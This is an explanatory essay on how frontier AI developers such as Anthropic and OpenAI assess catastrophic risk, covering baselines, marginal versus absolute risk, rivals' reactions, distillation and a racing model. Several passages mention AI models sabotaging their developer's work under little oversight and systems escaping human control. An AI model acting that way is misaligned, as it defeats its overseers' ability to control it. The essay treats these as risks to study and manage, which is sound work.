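# When AI developers assess risks that their own decisions change

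## How a developer's own choices enter its risk assessment

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish assessments of the risk that those models will contribute to a catastrophe. The dangers they consider include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Unlike the risk of an earthquake, this risk depends in large part on what the company does next, such as whether it releases a model, how large a successor it trains and how closely it monitors the model at work. Competitors react to those decisions, and their models carry risks of their own. The assessment's writers must decide which of these things to take as given and which to leave open, and that choice alone can double the estimated risk.

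### From assessment to decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on these documents. Companies' definitions of catastrophe vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has a looser definition that covers existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

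Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI sets two for each area of danger. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" when it opens an unprecedented kind of route. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development.

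People decide how test results affect a model's release. At OpenAI, staff test the model and compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or ask for stronger safeguards. Company leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures bring the risk down.

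OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the finding, OpenAI's first at that level, and called for stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The details above come from the April 2025 version.

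Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decision to continue. It issues one every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each one. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its employees could use. Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low in all four categories it examined. It then argued that continuing passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because staying at the frontier enabled it to do useful things, such as safety research and advising policymakers.

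Judging whether it is better for a company to continue than to stop requires more than checking a model against a threshold. Testers can establish whether a model is able to help with a weapon without knowing anything about the company's plans. But to compare continuing with stopping, assessors have to describe what would happen if the company stopped.

### The choices an assessment can fix or vary

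A developer assessing risk can take one of its own choices as given, assuming one value for it throughout the calculation, or treat it as variable and work out the risk separately for each option. At least six choices can go either way: release, the scale of training, internal use, safeguards, publication, and speed relative to rivals.

A company can decide whether to release a model separately from how fast to develop new ones. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than its best released model. It did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly either, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An assessor who takes "no release" as given can set aside misuse of Model 2 by customers, but not theft of the weights or problems inside the company. OpenAI paused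 some of its frontier training that month, after the evidence about Astra and a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The size and timing of the next training run are also decisions, but they are easy to overlook when assessing today's models.

Internal use matters most for the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work. Anthropic's February report described two illustrative cases. Serious sabotage is very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what they produce. It is "highly plausible" if models routinely carry out significant technical work with very little oversight. The cases differ in the models' abilities and in the amount of oversight, which the company decides.

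Safeguards cost money and can make a model less useful, and a developer can change them even after they are running. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to every use that might help a skilled team design a novel weapon, because, it said, filters that broad could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. An assessor who takes present safeguards as given is therefore also predicting that the company will keep them. Anthropic supports that prediction by promising to keep its later practice in line with what a risk report describes or to report any deviation.

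Publication covers research papers, technical details and the risk report itself. It can spread good safety methods, but it can also save a competitor months of work or help an attacker find weaknesses, which is why Anthropic reserves the right to redact its reports. Speed relative to rivals is the hardest of the six to specify, because it also depends on how fast the rivals move. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates pacing within a company, meaning decisions that put safety before speed, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between government and industry. A company controls its own pace, and can treat its rivals' pace either as given or as something that its own pace speeds up.

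To assess the risks of a decision, a company has to compare the options it is choosing between. This is difficult because other things would change along with its choice.

### An invented example with two developers

In this invented example, developer A is deciding whether to release a model, and the release would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. A rival, developer B, has a model whose release would carry a 2% chance. B does not want to lose customers, so it will release with probability 0.8 if A releases, but only 0.2 if A holds back.

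If A releases, the total risk is A's 1% plus 0.8 times B's 2%, or 2.6%. Assessors disagree about what to compare this with. An assessor who treats B's 0.8 probability of release as fixed calculates the risk without A's release as 0.8 times 2%, or 1.6%. An assessor who accounts for B's response uses the 0.2 probability that B releases if A holds back, and gets 0.4%.

| How the assessor treats B | Total risk if A holds back | Total risk if A releases | Rise from A's release |
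|---|---|---|---|
| B's 0.8 taken as given | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0 point |
| B's response counted | 0.4% | 2.6% | 2.2 points |

The assessors agree about how dangerous each model is and about what B will do if A releases. The entire 1.2-point gap comes from B's response, and equals the change in B's probability of release (0.6) times the risk of B's model (2%). In general, if *a* is the risk of A's release, *b* the risk of B's, *p*₁ the probability that B releases if A does, and *p*₀ the probability that B releases if A holds back, then A's release raises the risk by *a* + *b*(*p*₁ − *p*₀). Taking B as given means setting *p*₀ equal to *p*₁, so the second term disappears.

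The example adds small probabilities, which is only approximately correct. Two independent risks of 1% and 2% combine to 2.98%, because the case where both cause a catastrophe should count only once, and the exact total when A releases is about 2.58%. The difference doesn't matter for risks this small, but it would for large ones.

Developers call this kind of difference marginal risk. Its size depends on the situation used for comparison, and the table includes only two of the possible ones.

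### Why "B will release" is the wrong forecast

Suppose developer A's analysts ask a panel of good forecasters how likely developer B is to release its model this year, and the panel answers 80%. This forecast is unconditional, meaning that it accounts for everything that might happen, including A's own decision. If the forecasters are nearly sure that A will release, their 80% largely assumes that it does. If A's analysts then use 80% as the chance that B releases when A holds back, they include an effect of the release they are supposed to leave out.

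If the forecasters had thought A was equally likely to release or hold back, they would have answered 50%, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. A's release would then appear to raise the total from 1.0% to 2.0%. The rise is again one percentage point, as it would be with any other single forecast, because the same probability of B releasing is used in both cases and cancels out. Improving the single forecast therefore does not help. A needs two conditional forecasts, one of what B does if A releases and one of what B does if A holds back.

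"If" has to mean "as a result" here. Two companies, A and B, that received the same new chips in the same month might release models at the same time without influencing each other. B would then be much more likely to release in the months when A does, even though A holding back its model would do nothing to stop B.

A competitor may instead become more likely to release when a developer holds back. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and was giving his own views, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies close behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". In the invented example, that would raise B's probability of releasing above 0.8 when A holds back. If it rose to 0.9, A's release would add 0.8 points, less than if B did not react. Even if B were certain to release, A's release would add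 0.6 points. In that case, A's restraint would raise the total risk only if B's model carried a risk above 5% or A's absence did some other harm. Anthropic describes such harm when it argues that a developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

### Whether to count one's own influence

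The argument for counting a developer's effect on other developers is that the harm is real whichever developer's model causes it. In the example, an assessor who treats B as fixed leaves out more than half of the effect of A's decision. In its February report, Anthropic lists several ordinary ways such effects can arise. Other developers may train on the outputs of its models against its terms (distillation), may learn how to improve their own systems by studying Anthropic's, and may find it easier to get money and computing power because Anthropic has shown that there is a market.

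The 2.2 points are the amount by which A's decision changes the risk, not A's share of the blame. B may well be to blame for what B releases, as A might object, but that would not change the figure. B can run the same calculation for its own decision, and the two results need not add up to the total.

The argument against is more practical. Nobody has a good measurement of how much one developer influences another, and Anthropic calls its own acceleration of the field "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze". Anthropic is also unsure whether this acceleration raises or lowers risk. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but Anthropic thinks it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

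An estimate that nobody can check is also easy to bias. Once A has released its model, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had held back, so no later event can show that 0.2 was wrong. If A's analysts write 0.7 instead, the added risk falls from 2.2 points to 1.2. Working for a company that wants to release is enough to lead them to do this, even if they are honest. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic, under the old policy, to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding would have required a pause, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Those judgements were at least about models that Anthropic could test. Williams and Freund see a similar danger in rules that let a company proceed when its competitors are less careful, because such rules create an incentive to argue that the marginal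 increase in risk is small "even when it wasn't".

This is a good reason to distrust a developer's estimate of its influence, but a weaker reason to leave the estimate out. An assessor who takes B's behaviour as given is assuming that A's influence is zero, with no more evidence than the analyst who wrote 0.7. In its February report, Anthropic left acceleration out of the ratings for each danger and added it as a caveat to the overall conclusion. The caveat is candid about the uncertainty, but Anthropic's ratings still put the response of rivals at zero.

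## Choosing what to compare the risk with

The baseline is the situation an assessor compares a risk with. In the example with developers A and B, it was a world in which A held back. Developers also compare their models with a world without modern AI, the models of some past year, their own previous model, and whatever competitors offer today. The choice of baseline can change whether a model looks alarming or harmless.

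### What each baseline shows

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 3.0% with the models now on the market, and a developer's new model would raise it to 3.1%. Suppose also that the chance would be 1.2% if attackers had only the models of 2023, and 1.0% without modern AI. The developer could truthfully report an increase of 0.1, 1.9 or 2.1 percentage points, depending on which of these it compares against.

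The 2.1-point rise measures how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, which a government might want to know. It is a poor guide to the effect of this release, because earlier models and other companies caused nearly all of the rise. A related baseline is human performance. In Anthropic's February report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions about engineering harmless biological agents, and people with doctorates scored 0.14. The gap shows how well the model does on the test, which Anthropic called a weak signal, but it doesn't show how much likelier an attack has become.

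If developers compare risk with the world in a fixed past year, their baseline doesn't change. Anthropic uses such a baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. On that reading, a competitor's release cannot make the threshold harder to cross. The drawback is that a developer may keep paying for safeguards that no longer stop anyone, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

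The previous model is a good baseline for spotting sudden jumps and for deciding how far old evidence still applies. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 differed only moderately from Opus 4.5, and so treated Opus 4.5's record in wide use as partial evidence about Opus 4.6. But many small changes can add up to a large one, even when no model differs much from the one before it.

Comparing a new model with competitors' current models shows whether it would give attackers anything they cannot already get. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), reports that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this baseline, openly or by implication. This comparison leaves out how dangerous the existing models are, so the new model's 0.1-percentage-point increase would look just as small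 if the yearly chance of an attack were already 30%.

The world in which the developer holds back is the closest match to the decision it faces. Unlike the competitors' baseline, it includes what competitors' models would become, not only what they are now. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower, keeping in mind "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". By calling those risks unavoidable, Anthropic assumes that they do not depend on what it does. In the example with two developers, the same assumption cut the calculated effect of A's release from 2.2 points to 1.0.

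Readers often cannot tell which baseline a developer is using. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which they use. A developer should choose its baseline early, because if it waits until it has seen its test results, it can pick the one that gives the smallest risk estimate. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria during planning, before it identifies or analyses any risks (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

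To weigh harms against benefits, a developer also needs to use the same baseline for both. When Anthropic described the benefits of its work in February, it compared the present with a world in which it was no longer a frontier company. It counted the chance that other developers would copy its safety practices, but it had left its acceleration of those developers out of its risk ratings, and both effects are hard to measure.

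### Two meanings of "absolute risk"

Absolute risk also depends on these choices, and Anthropic uses the term in two ways. In the February report, it means the risk across the industry if all AI developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" of each danger, which it explains as the risk left after its own safeguards.

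The two can differ greatly. Suppose five developers have models that could each cause a catastrophe independently of the others. One careful developer's models carry a 0.5% risk after its safeguards, while the other four developers' models carry 2% each.

| What the assessor calculates | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk left after the careful developer's safeguards (the July policy's meaning) | 0.5% |
| Industry-wide risk if all five were like the careful developer (the February report's meaning) | 2.5% |
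| Industry-wide risk with the five developers as they are | 8.2% |
| Part of the 8.2% that would disappear without the careful developer, if the others did not react | 0.46 points |

The February definition is a useful test of a company's practices because it shows whether they would be good enough if everyone adopted them. But it doesn't account for the carelessness of real competitors, and the July definition leaves out competitors altogether. Neither definition measures the 8.2% risk that the public faces in this example.

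Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic refers to the "absolute level of risk being imposed industry-wide" by AI systems such as its own. If it finds that level high and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must publish further analysis, including a comparison with its competitors. Anthropic gives no number for "high". If the threshold were 5%, the five developers would exceed it as they are, but not if all five were copies of the careful one.

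The ambiguity did little harm in February because Anthropic gave the same ratings for sabotage and for known types of chemical and biological weapons whether it considered marginal or industry-wide risk. The August 2026 report again covers both absolute and marginal risk, and the blogger thezvi welcomed this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Readers of any such report still need to check whose models "absolute" risk includes.

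### Why developers use marginal risk

A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads may add little risk, because libraries hold the same explanation. If a developer blamed its model for the risk from information already in libraries, it would block useful answers without stopping any attacker. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI models whose weights anyone can download, examining how much risk these models add to that from existing technology.

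Differences are also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, as Williams and colleagues point out, so there is little evidence for calculating their total probability. Testers can still find out whether people get further with one tool than with another. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. They often lack correct answers for grading either one, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or can never be known.

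That reasoning works best when the new system replaces the old one. For such cases, European transport regulators have the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new AI model usually joins its competitors' models on the market, and the old risks remain. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a partial parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already hold may add relatively little risk. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

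Total risk can sometimes be estimated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks risk down into scenarios and estimates how often someone starts each one, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm follows. If criminals attempted a certain cyberattack 100 times a year, succeeded 2% of the time and did $50 million of damage with each success, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. An AI model that doubled their success rate would add $100 million a year. The same calculation gives both the total and the increase due to the model, and a regulator can compare the total with a limit.

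Cyberattacks are common enough that analysts can check such estimates against yearly damage figures. If the calculation predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the figures show no change, analysts can look for the mistake. Engineered pandemics have no yearly figures to check against, so the case for measuring differences is much stronger for them.

Marginal risk can also help people decide where to put their effort. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the heaviest testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Models level with the best closed ones would get standardised evaluations, and models well below them would get lighter checks. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce auditors. But the best closed models keep improving, so an open-weight model that called for the heaviest testing one year might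 qualify for lighter checks the next, even though it is no less dangerous. The framework cautions that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm the model could cause later.

### When competitors already offer the same help

The most common use of marginal risk is an argument about replacement. Suppose a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from developer B's model, and developer A's model is equally capable. If A releases its model with weak safeguards, the terrorist gains a second source of the same help, and the chance of an attack hardly changes. Strong safeguards would then cost A money and annoy its customers for almost no benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used versions of this argument to justify provisions that let them lower their safeguards.

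The argument is logically sound, but whether it applies to a real case depends on facts that A has trouble finding out. The first of Williams and colleagues' three steps is to establish whether B's model has really crossed the capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. A company that cannot settle this for its own model will struggle to do so for a competitor's, for which it may have only a press release and some test scores obtained by different methods. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, which helps, but they cannot count on that access.

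A then has to establish that B's safeguards are weaker than its own. B may keep some of them secret for security reasons, and A may not be able to detect others by using B's model. Two companies can also get equal protection from different techniques. Developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work, so they have no common scale for comparing them.

Finally, A has to show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It must decide how large an increase is "meaningful", and which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much, without exceeding that. Competitive pressure encourages A to overrate B's model and underrate B's safeguards in the earlier steps. Either mistake leads A to overestimate the risk B has already created, which can make this last step look easier than it is.

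Even if A gets all the facts right, the argument holds for misuse only if attackers know that B's model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from having both models. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely.

Even when two models are equally capable, it can matter a lot whether attackers know about the unprotected one and how easily they can switch to it. Suppose that 30 of every 100 would-be attackers know about B's unprotected model and can get it running, which may take special hardware and some skill if it is an open-weight model, and that 90 of the 100 already use A's well-known product. If A drops its safeguards, the number who can readily get dangerous help rises from 30 to at least 90, but an assessor who compared only the models' test scores would find no change.

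Widely publicised models and simple interfaces would narrow that gap, and Williams and colleagues accept that switching is probably easy in most cases. The replacement argument is strongest when B's model is famous, free, easy to use and has no safeguards, and weaker when the model is obscure or only experts have noticed what it can do.

The remaining condition fails if two models are more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues rely on Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). An attacker might take the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job to a capable model with good filters, and the openly malicious parts to a weaker model with none. Testing each model separately would miss this. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so the paper supports the possibility of such combinations but doesn't measure how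 much they would add today. To find that out, an assessor has to test the new model together with the models attackers already have.

### Accidents and loss of control

Replacement makes sense for misuse because an attacker needs only one source of help. Accidents don't involve an attacker choosing between sources. When a chatbot gives harmful medical advice or encourages users' delusions, it harms more people as more people use it. If A lowers its safeguards to match B's, it exposes its customers to a danger they had been protected from, and B's customers are no safer.

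The result can differ when A is deciding whether to release a model at all. If A withholds its model, customers may go to B, and if B has weaker safeguards, more people could be exposed than if A had released its model with good ones. A therefore needs to assess withholding a model separately from releasing one with less protection.

The risk of losing control of an AI system also tends to grow with the number of systems. If each of two systems has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. The second system adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly as much as if it were the only one. With ten such systems, the chance of at least one escape would be about 9.6%.

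The systems might not be independent. If two developers used the same flawed training method, both systems might fail in the same circumstances. If they always fail together and either failure is enough for catastrophe, the total stays at 1%. But Williams and colleagues worry that escaped systems could exchange code and strategies or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, which would raise the harm above the simple sum. Nobody has good figures for either effect, but setting the second system's contribution to zero means assuming that the two always fail together.

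The forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the whole idea of marginal risk with a comparison of this type. It describes a laboratory that does dangerous virus research with poor security and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or 11.4% over a year. A second, independent laboratory of the same kind would raise the yearly risk to 21.4%. The post treats marginal risk as an excuse to ignore one's own laboratory, but the correct marginal calculation gives no such excuse, because closing either laboratory would still remove 10 percentage points. The excuse would come from wrongly treating the second laboratory as a replacement for the first.

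### How small increases accumulate

Developers can get every comparison right and still let total risk rise without limit. Suppose a rule lets any company release a model if it raises the current level of risk by no more than 10%. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release raises risk by the full 10%, the risk is more than double the original after eight releases, 2.6 times the original after ten, and almost eleven times after 25.

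The releases can come from different companies, so each company may have contributed only one or two. Each developer can then correctly report that its model raised the risk by only a tenth. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called it "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also examines the danger of shifting towards baselines that already include the riskiest available models.

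A fixed baseline changes the result only if the limit applies to the total. If regulators allowed each release to add 10% of the original risk, ten releases would still double the risk. If they required the total to stay within 10% of the original, the first release could use up the whole allowance, leaving none for the rest. Companies would then have to agree on who gets to use the allowance, which is one reason they might prefer the moving baseline.

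Standards can also fall quickly. If every company measures itself against the least careful one, a single company that drops its safeguards gives all the others a justification for doing the same. Williams and colleagues think this could happen unless a government steps in, because the companies compete so fiercely. A gradual decline may be harder to stop, because no single step looks reckless.

### Harms with several sufficient causes

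Marginal risk can also be close to zero for every company even when the companies together make a disaster nearly certain. The same problem arises in legal cases where several causes would each, or in small groups, have been enough to produce the harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one mine had protected the worker, the other four would still have caused the disease, so each company can truthfully say that its own neglect made no difference.

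Under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" its conduct, so all five companies would escape liability. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore set the test aside and hold each company liable for failing to protect its workers. Williams and colleagues think that AI companies could face similar claims, particularly if they recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none. Such a company could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

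Meta's 2025 safety framework contained the same test. A model crossed its critical threshold if a given threat scenario would not occur without that model. On a literal reading, if two companies released equally capable models and either was enough for the scenario, neither model would cross the threshold, because the scenario could occur without it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

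A similar case came up in the debate around *marginal risk is bs*. One side argued that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. The other side replied with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI able to kill everyone. The first such AI decides the outcome for everyone, and it has only a 10% chance of being safe.

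With these numbers, the chance that at least one developer succeeds in building the system is 99.2%, and the chance of catastrophe is 90% of that, or 89.3%. If one developer drops out, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 86.4%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 2.9 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The three marginal risks add up to 8.6 points, but the risk would fall by 89.3 points if all three developers stopped.

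Each developer in this example is right that stopping alone would achieve little, but that does not mean its work is nearly safe or that nothing could be done about the danger. Even an accurate marginal figure would not reveal this problem. The industry-wide figure in Anthropic's February sense would, because it assumes that every developer behaves alike.

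## Estimating how rivals respond to a release or a larger model

The example with developers A and B gave B's probability of release as 0.8 if A releases and 0.2 if A holds back. Assessors at a real company have to estimate these probabilities. Some evidence, such as an internal order or a sudden change in network traffic, shows a company acting because of a competitor. Much of the rest shows only that one company released a model some months after another, which could also happen if both were following the same research.

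### How one developer's choice reaches others

A strong release can push competitors to hurry. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on key benchmarks, and moved resources from planned products into a response. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), an essay by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, says that Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its R1 model. But neither case shows what A's assessors need to know, which is how much sooner the company released anything and whether its next model was more dangerous.

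A release can also prove that an approach works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors could tell from the release alone which approach to pursue. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. This explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't show that o1 led to R1. Researchers had already speculated that extra computation when answering would bring new abilities, so DeepSeek might have been working on R1 before o1 appeared. Knowing when DeepSeek committed staff and chips to the project would help to settle this.

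Investors also react to releases, sometimes in unexpected ways. Anthropic worries that its success makes it easier for other developers to raise money. But Gul notes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) that DeepSeek's sudden success in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. A fall like that could make it harder for American developers to raise money, or frighten them into spending more.

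A larger training run may also leave fewer chips for other developers. Computing power is already spread very unevenly. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026). But a company with fewer chips does not become proportionally less capable. An analyst told Osmonbekov (*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026) that Chinese developers, short of computing power, had made one of the most expensive calculations in language models about ten times cheaper. US export controls contributed to that shortage, so the case doesn't show how much one company's purchases affect another.

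Methods also spread between companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, a model that anyone can download. American developers have in turn built products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026). The influence is certain in these cases because the second company used the first one's work, but we don't know how long the second company would have taken without it.

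### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, leaves better records than the other channels because the stronger model's owner can log the requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. One technique was to ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produced step-by-step training material.

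These campaigns also provide the clearest documented reaction to a release. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. These figures come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the dispute, but Chinese publications also describe distilling US models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In one paper from November 2024, two months after o1's release, researchers in Shanghai described using about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train an Alibaba model.

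On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming those four companies, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that distillation had been "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

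Even where distillation happened, sources disagree about how much it explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike who has called the practice theft, described it as "part of the reason".

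Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open model Olmo, tried to estimate the effect in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. The exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax might amount to 150–400 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 20 billion in one of the datasets used to fine-tune Olmo 3. That could noticeably improve a model, although researchers have also seen models get worse after training on a strong model's outputs. Lambert concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor and that its effect would be hard to express in months.

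One reason is that developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Another company's outputs cannot replace those attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for this later training. A good starting point can still save a developer time, so the effect of distillation is limited but not necessarily small.

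A controlled experiment avoids some of this guesswork. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained on only the questions and final answers. The worked solutions helped much less on a harder set of problems, where the model scored 12–16% with them and 11% with final answers alone. The model was far smaller than those Chinese companies sell, so these percentages don't carry over to their models.

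Trends in benchmark scores cannot settle the dispute. SCSP puts the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The US agencies say the distillation campaigns began by late 2024, so the lead grew again while the alleged campaigns were under way, but it might have grown more without them.

Distillation can change how dangerous B's model is as well as when it appears. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that someone who distils a model can copy its abilities without its safety measures. A can reduce this effect without withholding its model, for instance by hiding the model's reasoning or watching for suspicious accounts. In the economic model of *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a large enough penalty deters copying completely if detection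 is reliable.

### How a race can reduce safety

Game theory is another way to model rivals' behaviour. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

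A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

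Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because with probability *s* the AI is safe and the team gains *e*, its enmity towards the rival. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by *ε*. The two effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

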